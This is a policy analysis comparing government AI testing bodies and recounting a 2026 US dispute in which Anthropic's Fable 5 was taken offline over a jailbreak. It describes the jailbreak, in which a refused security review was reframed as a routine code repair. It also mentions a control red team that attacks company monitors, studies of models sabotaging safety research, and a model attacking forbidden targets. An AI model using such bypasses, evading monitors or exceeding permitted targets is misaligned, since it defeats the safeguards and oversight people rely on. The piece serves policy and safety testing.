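By the spring of 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could solve almost all of the longest tasks in UK AISI's set of single-skill hacking tests, which would take an expert up to 12 hours. AISI could no longer tell how long a task would have to be before the models started to fail, so its estimates for the two models had very wide upper margins.

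AISI capped the models at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable. The cap understates the models' ability, but without it, AISI said, "success rates are so high that time horizons become impossible to calculate" (quoted in ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*).

Harder tests solve this only for a while, as Zero Energy has shown. Time and cost can still separate models that all pass. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra was much faster than GPT-6 Astra, and its quickest attack took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Adding human defenders who try to stop the model is the obvious next step, but they would have to be on duty for every run.

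A government therefore has to keep paying for new tests. It can save some money on the old ones with AISI's tool optstop, which ends a test once the estimate is precise enough and uses the remaining computing power where the result is still uncertain.

### Ability after the test, and danger before release

A model can become more dangerous after a government has tested it, even if its weights never change. Someone may build a better scaffold, connect it to a new tool, or pay for longer runs as computing gets cheaper. Testers can allow for this by measuring the model at several computing budgets, estimating what it would do with a larger one, and testing it again after release. Giving each result an expiry date would help keep officials from relying on a reassuring score from a year ago.

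Developers also use strong models internally for weeks or months before release. Anthropic's lattice cryptography results in November came from a Claude model that the public could not use. A government that tests models only just before release would learn of such abilities late. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge during development itself, and that several of the practices for managing them have not kept up.

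Developers monitor their internal agents partly with automated systems, and these monitors need testing too. AISI has a "control red team" that attacks frontier companies' monitors to find behaviour the monitors would miss. It has also studied whether models would sabotage AI safety research if a company used them to do it.

This kind of testing needs much deeper access than a check before release, because the testers have to see how a company operates internally. AISI is asking companies to develop common practices with it and does not want to impose requirements. This approach may well give AISI access sooner than waiting for a law would, but a company with poor internal controls has the most reason to decline.

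### What only a state can supply

Private testers can do most of the measuring. The company Irregular designs hacking tasks and tests new models on them, and SpecterOps helped AISI build Zero Energy. Such companies can often pay more than a government and hire faster. The table shows what a state can add that these companies cannot.

| Part of evaluation capacity | What private testers can do | What a state can add |
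|---|---|---|
| Access | Negotiate agreements with developers | A legal duty to provide access, if lawmakers create one |
| Staff | Hire experienced hackers and engineers | Security clearances, for its own staff or for contractors |
| Secure computing | Build sandboxes and ranges | Approval to run tests on classified systems |
| Threat knowledge | Study public reports and attacks on their clients | Intelligence about attackers and about flaws that nobody has published |
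| Methods | Design tasks, elicit ability, score and publish | Money for work that no customer would buy, and agreements with other governments |
| Standing | Publish results and advise clients | Official warnings, and legal orders where the law allows them |

Testing methods are the easiest thing for states to share. The international network of testing institutes, whose members include the UK, the US, the EU, Japan and Kenya, completed its first guidance on good evaluation practice in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Threat knowledge is much harder to share, because an intelligence agency may expose a source by explaining why it wants a particular test.

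In the water company case, ministers could hire a private firm to build the range, run the fifty attempts and calculate the interval. But the firm could not find out on its own whether the gang is already looking for a way into the controllers, and it could not order a water company to disconnect the controllers. If the intelligence is secret and none of the firm's staff have clearances, the government may not be able to tell the firm why it wants the test. Officials would then have to design part of the test themselves, which they can do only if the government already employs people who know how.

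## The testing bodies governments have built

Britain and the United States already employ people to test frontier AI, at AISI and CAISI, which have agreed to share research and test models together. Neither body can compel a company to cooperate, but by mid-2026 AISI had influence with companies and ministers, while CAISI struggled to get its own government to listen, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

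### AISI and CAISI compared

| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Directorate of a ministry, with no statute of its own | Centre inside NIST, with no statute of its own |
| Budget | $80–90 million a year in mid-2026, and a further £120 million announced in October | About $15 million in the 2026 financial year |
| Staff | More than three times CAISI's | Less than a third of AISI's |
| Access to closed models | Voluntary agreements, including with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Cohere | Voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
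| Testing | More than 30 models by December 2025 | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
| Publication | Test results, research papers, an incident report and free testing software | Assessments of Chinese models, research posts and guidance; the administration halted model reports in June 2026 |
| Security links | The NCSC, intelligence agencies and defence scientists | The TRAINS taskforce, which includes the NSA, CISA and the Energy Department |
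| Visible effect on releases | Companies fix flaws it finds and credit it in their safety documents | Little in 2026 |

AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding according to Transformer, and about eight times according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The figures differ only because ABC News counts just the $10 million CAISI gets from Congress each year, while Transformer adds half of a $10 million loan that covers two years. The gap will probably widen. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised AISI an additional £120 million, or $161 million as converted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If AISI spread that over four years, the yearly increase would be more than twice CAISI's annual budget.

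The testing totals are harder to compare because the British figure, from *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), counts models, while the American one counts evaluations, and one model can go through several.

Because neither institute was set up by statute, a minister can rename it or change its work without asking the legislature, as Kyle and Lutnick both did in 2025. Labour promised binding rules for the few companies that make the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto. But when an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the UK government replied that expert regulators should regulate most AI "at the point of use". It gave much the same answer to a peer who asked about binding functions that October. That approach works for a hospital or a bank that uses a model, since each has a regulator, but it barely addresses the company that built the model.

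AISI makes up for some of this with good connections. Adam Beaumont, who became its interim director in September 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. He describes exercises and briefings in which AISI helped national security officials plan for new AI capabilities. Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, but gave up the two full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. She is now AISI's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

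AISI has therefore changed leaders too, but the new ones still have access to the prime minister. The current directors wrote to Burnham in November, in the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). According to The Straits Times, AISI has said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems.

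The documents companies publish with new models show most clearly how government testing affects them. Transformer found that those for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities discovered by AISI and none by CAISI. This suggests that AISI has had more effect, but companies choose whom to credit, and CAISI may have reported flaws privately. CAISI had the skill to find security flaws in 2025, when OpenAI credited it with finding two in ChatGPT Agent. Combined with a known attack, they could have let an intruder take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Neither body is known to have stopped a release.

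### CAISI's 2026

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a respected researcher who had worked at Anthropic, became director of CAISI. The White House removed him after four days, partly because of the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, according to Transformer. Chris Fall replaced him.

At about the same time, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters reported this in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information.

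CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May (the date given in Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*). The agreements cover tests before release, assessments afterwards and joint research, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions. Before the end of the month, the Commerce Department removed the section about the new agreements from its website without explanation. The removal made it harder for outsiders to check what the companies had promised, though it doesn't by itself show that the agreements ended.

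In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. The same month, the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. CAISI seems to have tested one of them only days earlier, and Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. But Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle between people with access to the president, in which CAISI's results apparently had little influence. CAISI also played only a small part when the government delayed and then approved GPT-5.6.

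Fall resigned in July after three months as director, and Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. By then OpenAI, one of the companies CAISI tests, had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

In October the White House planned to move three senior CAISI officials into its own offices, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. ABC News reported that critics feared political interference with the centre's findings, while others thought that being closer to Trump might bring the centre prominence and money.

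AISI gained a lot from its closeness to the prime minister, so the optimists have a point. But AISI also publishes its findings, so anyone can compare them with what ministers say about them. If CAISI moves closer to the White House and still doesn't publish its findings, outsiders won't be able to make that comparison.

### Tests of Chinese models

The June halt had at least one exception. On 17 July NIST released CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), on an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had published a month before. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release. Its overall ability was similar to GPT-5.2's, a model six months older, and its cyber ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a model four months older. AISI has found nearly the same gap on cyber tasks.

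CAISI combines its test results into a single scale, on which a gain of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. For example, if one model solves half the tasks, a model 400 points above it should solve about ten out of eleven. This lets CAISI plot the best American and Chinese models on one chart, even when it has not run them all on exactly the same tests.

GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking and jailbreaks somewhat better than other Chinese open-weight models, though its results on safeguards were mixed. NIST (2026) added that CAISI measured only resistance to jailbreaks written as prompts. The finding is therefore useful to businesses that want to use GLM-5.2, but it hardly matters for judging the threat from hackers, who can get around the safeguards of a downloaded copy.

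Chinese open-weight models are convenient for CAISI to test because it can download the weights, run them on its own computers and publish the results without anyone's permission, and because no American company will complain. Besides backdoors, CAISI's remit covers "malign foreign influence", which NIST lists in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. In its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, for example, CAISI counted how often the models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives.

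These tests help American buyers and officials who set export controls. But the models in the summer's disputes were American, and the public cannot read what CAISI found about them. A centre that publishes mainly on foreign models also invites suspicion that it works for its own country's industry, even when its measurements are sound.

### The TRAINS taskforce

CAISI leads unclassified evaluations, so it depends on other agencies for secret knowledge. It works with them through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which the US government set up in November 2024. According to NIST, the first members included the Defense Department, the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The members develop tests and assess risks together, and they attack models to find weaknesses.

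This arrangement makes sense. Even the questions a tester asks a model about nuclear weapons may be secret, and the Energy Department's laboratories have the cleared physicists and approved computers for such tests. CAISI has relationships with the companies, and its staff know how to get a model to perform at its best.

But the taskforce did not prepare the government well for Claude Mythos Preview. IFP, a Washington think tank, reports that the White House hastily set up another interagency group after the model appeared, and that CISA, a member of TRAINS from the start, still had no access to the model weeks later. A taskforce can bring agencies together to design a test, but its chair cannot make a company give every member access to the model, and CAISI has no authority over the larger departments on the taskforce.

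### What a fully staffed CAISI would cost

IFP estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year. It reached this figure in four steps:

1. It collected the jobs that Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and Lutnick's announcement had given CAISI.
2. It estimated the staff each job would need, after talking to testing organisations and looking at staffing at AISI and similar bodies.
3. It priced each person at about $350,000 a year, which covers a salary of $195,200 and the associated costs.
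4. It added support staff, a 10% margin for overheads, and then a further 10% for contractors and 8% for computing.

Building evaluations and standards would cost the most, at $24.6 million. Running the evaluations and following developments in AI would cost $13.7 million, sharing results and working on international standards $10.2 million, and bringing experts into government $3.5 million. These add up to $52 million, and the additions in the fourth step account for most of the rest.

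Computing would cost only about $5.7 million by IFP's percentages, so the estimate depends mostly on salaries. IFP acknowledges that senior researchers cost more than the flat rate it uses. It also assumes that a set of tests can last for many years without major changes, which would free staff for other work. AISI's experience suggests that hacking tests, at least, don't last that long, because models have beaten one cyber range after another. The true cost may well be higher than $84 million.

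IFP's comparison with Britain is less convincing. IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on its institute if it matched the share of government spending that Britain devotes to its own. But US federal spending is about four times total British public spending, which would put the figure nearer $350 million. A narrower measure of British spending would raise it.

A "limited" CAISI would cost $26 million and run basic evaluations of new American and foreign models. The White House requested $27 million for fiscal year 2027, but prepared the request before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out.

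Congress has moved more slowly. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to write CAISI into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill would authorise $20 million, less than even the limited version needs. Some lawmakers wanted closer to the $100 million in a separate draft bill, but a House rule stopped them from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money in another law. In November, ABC News reported that CAISI's allocation was still $10 million a year.

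CAISI's small budget is partly the administration's choice, because the administration could increase it substantially without Congress. IFP notes that NIST's laboratories share an account of about $1.1 billion, of which roughly 70% is flexible. Raising CAISI's budget from $15 million to $84 million would take about 9% of the flexible part. Other laboratories would lose that money, so Raman would face opposition within NIST.

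### Why the two institutes have fared so differently

AISI tests and publishes more than CAISI because it has more money. CAISI's smaller budget does not explain why the White House removed a director after four days, halted the reports or ignored a test CAISI had already run. With five times the staff, CAISI would have produced more findings, but the same officials could have ignored those too.

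Party politics explains more of this. A Conservative government founded AISI, and Labour kept and enlarged it, so neither party sees it as the other's project. CAISI began under Biden and passed to Trump's officials, who were suspicious of the word "safety". They twice gave it a new mission and name, but some of them distrusted Anthropic, where Burns had worked, and others wanted the government to interfere less with AI companies.

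The two systems of government also differ, so Transformer doubts that the United States could simply copy AISI. A British prime minister with a majority can create a directorate, fund it and protect it without passing a law. CAISI needs money from Congress and support from NIST, the Commerce Department and the White House, and any of them can hold it back.

Britain also has more need of such a body. *From Turing to Tomorrow* describes how the British government asked existing regulators to deal with uses of AI and avoided regulating the technology directly. That left ministers without a regulator that understood the models. The government's founding paper for the institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, gave it the job of keeping the country from being surprised by progress at the frontier. Most of that progress happens abroad, and Taylor's *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026)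 credits AISI with keeping Britain in touch with developments in the United States and China.

American officials can also learn about frontier models from the NSA, the national laboratories or the chief executives of AI companies. A weak CAISI therefore doesn't prove that the US government knows little about these models. It does mean that the knowledge is held by agencies that publish less and by companies with a stake in what officials conclude.

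CAISI probably lacks influence mainly because of politics, and has low output mainly because it is short of money. If so, the extra funds Congress is considering would pay for more tests but wouldn't make anyone use them.

### How far AISI depends on goodwill

A company that expects a bad result can give AISI too little time, send it an early version of the model or refuse access. AISI might also soften its criticism to keep its access, and outsiders would have trouble noticing. Taylor describes the institute as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow.

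AISI's publications are the best evidence against the charge that it is lenient with companies. It has reported universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and it showed that GPT-6 Astra attacked forbidden targets more often than its predecessors. Companies accept this scrutiny because AISI helps them find vulnerabilities before criminals do. Beaumont reports that joint work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological safeguards uncovered dozens of them. AISI can also test open-weight models without anyone's permission.

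The British government as a whole has more to lose than AISI does. Its agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere include a commitment to work with AISI but also cover wider cooperation. The October package that gave AISI its £120 million also included a new biosecurity laboratory, to which OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in credits for using their models. There is no sign that this has influenced AISI's tests, but it gives a minister deciding whether to publish a damaging result a reason to hesitate.

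The goodwill of companies is not enough either. In the autumn of 2026 they withheld new models from AISI because the White House had asked them to. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. This would help with a reluctant company, but much less if Washington told the company not to comply, because it could then obey both governments only by staying out of the British market.

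### The EU AI Office and Germany's planned institute

The European Union gave its AI Office legal powers before the office had much ability to test models. Under the AI Act, a company whose general-purpose model poses systemic risk must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through the office.

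The EU's AI Office starts by demanding documents. If these are not enough, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the company must provide access, including to the source code if necessary. The Commission can then require the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

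The AI Office can therefore test and compel, but companies do not need its approval before a release. It also relies on outside help for much of the technical work. In 2025 the Commission sought contractors, at a cost of about €9 million, to help it assess dangers such as cyber-attacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The office's lack of threat knowledge is harder to fix, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and it has no equivalent of GCHQ or the NSA to draw on.

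Germany's planned institute could supply some of what is missing, because it could draw on the country's intelligence services and its cyber security agency, the BSI. It could test open-weight models, and closed ones if their developers agreed, and advise the German government. But it could not use the AI Act to compel a frontier developer to cooperate, because the Act gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise general-purpose models. Its tests would have more influence if the Commission appointed its specialists as experts or acted on their findings.

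### Japan, South Korea and China

Japan founded its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside a government agency that promotes information technology. The institute has mostly written guides, including guides to evaluating models and to attacking them to find weaknesses. It can test models with a developer's cooperation, but it cannot compel developers to cooperate. Japan's 2025 AI law lets the government investigate harmful uses and give companies guidance, but it sets no penalties for companies that ignore the guidance.

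South Korea separates testing from enforcement. Its institute, which opened in November 2024 within a state-funded research centre, tests and advises. The science ministry enforces the country's AI law, which came into force in January 2026 and requires the developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks. The ministry can investigate a company and order it to correct a violation. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Such a fine would hardly affect a frontier developer, so the ministry's main leverage is the bad publicity of an official order.

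China requires testing before release. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions presented as a counterpart to AISI in February 2025, is a network of universities and research bodies with no power over companies. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has that power, and since 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. Under a 2024 technical standard, the model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer. The assessment deals mainly with what a chatbot tells its users, including about politics, so a model could pass it and still be able to write a working exploit.

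## From test result to government order: the United States in 2026

American developers, unlike Chinese ones, do not need the government's permission to release a model. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that disclaimed any such requirement. Ten days later his administration used export law to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and by the end of June OpenAI was holding back a new model at the government's request.

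### What Executive Order 14409 set up

The order creates a voluntary scheme for models that are unusually good at hacking. According to the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it works in four steps:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting CISA, the national cyber director and the president's science adviser.
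2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model.
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, which use the model early to secure critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, and the order sets no limit on the time between that release and the public one. A company that follows every step could therefore wait much longer than a month to sell its model. Lobbying reportedly cut the government's period from 90 days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

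The order leaves the decisive judgement to the NSA, while NIST, which houses CAISI, is only one of several bodies that the lead agencies must consult. The NSA knows a great deal about hacking and can keep a benchmark secret, but it publishes very little.

Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that White House adviser David Sacks secured this provision because he thinks licensing would let the biggest companies capture their regulator.

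The clause is weaker than it sounds because it only stops officials from citing section 3 as their authority for a licensing system. They may still use other laws, and section 5 leaves every department's existing powers intact, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. The department's June order to Anthropic went against the spirit of section 3(c) but did not violate its terms.

The order also came without new money. It told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes, but the Congressional Research Service points out that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for one in 2027. The service also warns that hackers might target the federal systems where the scheme would collect sensitive details about models and threats.

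### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had informed the government about the launch several times and that officials had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

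That week, researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way past Fable's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how the news reached the government. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, who was leading the response to Mythos because of the danger to the financial system. Jassy did so the same day, and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. At least five other companies called senior officials, according to Axios.

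At about 1 p.m. the next day, by the company's account, the government told Anthropic that it had 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was minor. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring a licence before any foreign national anywhere could use either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had taken both models offline.

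Americans could legally have kept using the models. But under export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The ban therefore covered a Canadian student in Ohio and many of Anthropic's engineers, as well as users abroad. The order took effect at once, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". A billing address shows roughly where customers live but not their citizenship, so Anthropic could be sure of complying only if it cut off everyone. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) suggests that a full shutdown may also have served a political purpose.

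### Two accounts of the jailbreak

Sacks gave the administration's account the day after the order. He said a trusted partner had found a jailbreak in the guardrails that separate Fable from Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. He said officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had "reluctantly" imposed the export control when he refused (Tom's Hardware, *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*). Other officials said they had spent hours asking the company to cooperate (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

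Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and its results minor, and said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had offered only verbal evidence of it. In a longer account on 30 June, Anthropic added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

The company had asked Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has advised the government, to read Amazon's report. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) describes her findings. Fable refused to review some code for security problems but did much the same work when the researchers presented it as an ordinary repair. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the repairs to learn where the flaws were.

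Moussouris thought that defenders needed this kind of help. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argued that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying would only make the model worse for defence. Anthropic then trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. But the filter also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often, so she was right that a fix would make the model worse for defence.

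The two sides mostly disagree about where the danger starts. Anthropic sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past them still finds nothing dangerous. Anthropic says Amazon's researchers got only as far as this safety margin. An official who had heard Anthropic call the underlying model too dangerous for the public could reasonably find any gap in the filters alarming.

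### The reversals, and the staged release of GPT-5.6

Senior Anthropic engineers went to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by 16 June. Ten days later, Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable stayed offline, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. This suggests that by then officials cared at least as much about who used the model as about the jailbreak.

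The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations while Anthropic and the government discussed access for others. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026). It also offered government testers computing power, staff to work alongside them, and earlier access to its models and safeguards. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce".

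OpenAI had a new model, GPT-5.6, ready during the dispute. On 25 June it emerged that the White House's offices for cyber security and for science and technology had asked the company to release it only to approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch.

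OpenAI complied the next day and gave a preview to about 20 companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving customers one at a time, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI presented the restriction as voluntary but wrote, according to Cybersecurity Dive, that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

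The two-week wait was close to the short check that many supporters of oversight have in mind. But OpenAI learned of the request shortly before its launch, and nobody published what the government was testing for or what result would have led it to refuse.

### Why access to a model might count as an export

For the order to Anthropic to be lawful, the Commerce Department has to be right about four things:

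- It can impose a licence requirement by private letter.
- An AI model is "technology" under the export rules.
- A person who uses the model on Anthropic's servers receives that technology.
- The danger justifies a licence requirement for every foreign national.

The department has a solid legal basis for the letter. Commerce uses an "is informed" letter to notify one company that it now needs a licence, and the requirement takes effect without public consultation. It has regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and on a separate regulation covering items that might reach the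 military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

It is less clear that a model is technology in the legal sense. The law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter did not name such an item. A model's weights would fit the definition better, as Rozenshtein argues. But Anthropic's weights stay on its servers, so a control on them would affect almost no one except the foreign employees who handle them.

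Most of the legal doubt is about whether access to Fable counts as an export. Users send a question and receive an answer, but never see the weights or the source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release of the model's technology. The department's export bureau issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export unless the user also receives the technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website in June. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the bureau already had that power.

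The government could reply that enough access amounts to possession. A rival can ask a model many questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. But the export rules already deal with a similar case. Giving a foreign national in the United States the version of a program that a computer runs is not a deemed export, even though programmers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it through slow and difficult work.

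Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government. If Fable wrote a working exploit for a foreign hacker, the answer itself might be controlled technology, even if access to the model was not. But the letter restricted the models and did not mention particular answers. The argument also supports a blanket ban only if Anthropic's filters fail to stop the dangerous answers, which is a technical question.

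Loveless (2026) sets out a broader case for the government in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. On this argument, export law has always covered software and other intangible technology, and a model with both peaceful and hostile uses is the kind of thing it is meant to control. This argument is a good reason for Congress to extend the law, but it doesn't show that existing law already covers remote use.

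The order's scope is also hard to defend. Mayer Brown thinks the models' capabilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But the regulation names particular countries, and Lutnick's order covered British and Canadian civilians as well as Chinese spies.

Anthropic might also have relied on an exception for software that is already widely available. This would have required it to claim that it had distributed the model to the public, which would have been awkward to combine with its main argument that it had not released the model to anyone.

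Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later, so a court may have little left to decide. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, said that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", and the government would probably have had trouble defending the claim about access. But a lawsuit takes months, and Anthropic faced criminal penalties that same evening, so even a doubtful legal theory was enough to take the models offline.

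### The evidence behind the decision

On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick which technical evaluations lay behind his order and who had prepared them. They also asked whether the department had tested other models against the same standard, and what would persuade it to lift the restriction (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). The members requested answers by 26 June, and Lutnick first relaxed the controls that day.

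The known technical evidence was Amazon's report. Bessent, Lutnick and White House officials weighed it within about a day, and CAISI seems to have had little influence, though it is part of Lutnick's department. The NSA may have influenced the officials more. It had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite.

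The best public evidence about the jailbreak comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the result. It found that three other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws that Fable did. All eight models it tested could write the same exploit demonstration. One of them was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, so a ban on exporting American models could not keep it from foreign hackers.

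About 100 security professionals made a similar point when they wrote in an open letter that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. But Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report. If so, the other signatories were relying on her description or Anthropic's.

Anthropic's comparison also doesn't show whether the bypass works on harder code. Amazon's researchers used code with known flaws, which weaker models could also find, so the comparison shows only that their examples were easy. To find out whether the bypass works beyond those, testers would have to use it on code with flaws that other models miss and see whether Fable finds them.

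CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards, and its researchers agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic. If this is accurate, it is awkward for the government, because the old safeguards had alarmed it. The administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments that month, so the public knows CAISI's opinion only through Anthropic.

Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much an attacker gains over existing tools, how many kinds of attack the technique helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's technique was easy to use and probably easy to discover, so its seriousness depended mainly on the attacker's gain and the range of attacks, both of which testers can measure.

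The table separates the questions that a testing body could have answered in June from those that it could not.

| Question | Public evidence in June | Who could have answered it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the bypass provide abilities that other public models lacked? | Anthropic's comparison, using Amazon's examples | A testing body, by giving easy and hard code to several models |
| Did it help with whole attacks as well as single flaws? | Moussouris and Anthropic said no | A testing body, by trying variations of the bypass on a cyber range |
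| Had a hostile group already used it? | Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China, but not why | Intelligence agencies, with Anthropic's records of use |
| Were government networks ready for such a model? | One official said that they needed a few more weeks | CISA and the NSA |
| Was the remaining risk acceptable? | None, because this is a political judgement | Elected officials and the people they appoint |

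CAISI already had an agreement to test Anthropic's models, so it could probably have answered the first two questions within a few days. The answers alone would not have decided the matter, but if CAISI had found that the bypass gave users nothing beyond what GPT-5.5 already offered, the government would have had little reason to restrict Fable and not its rivals.

### Acting fast or acting arbitrarily

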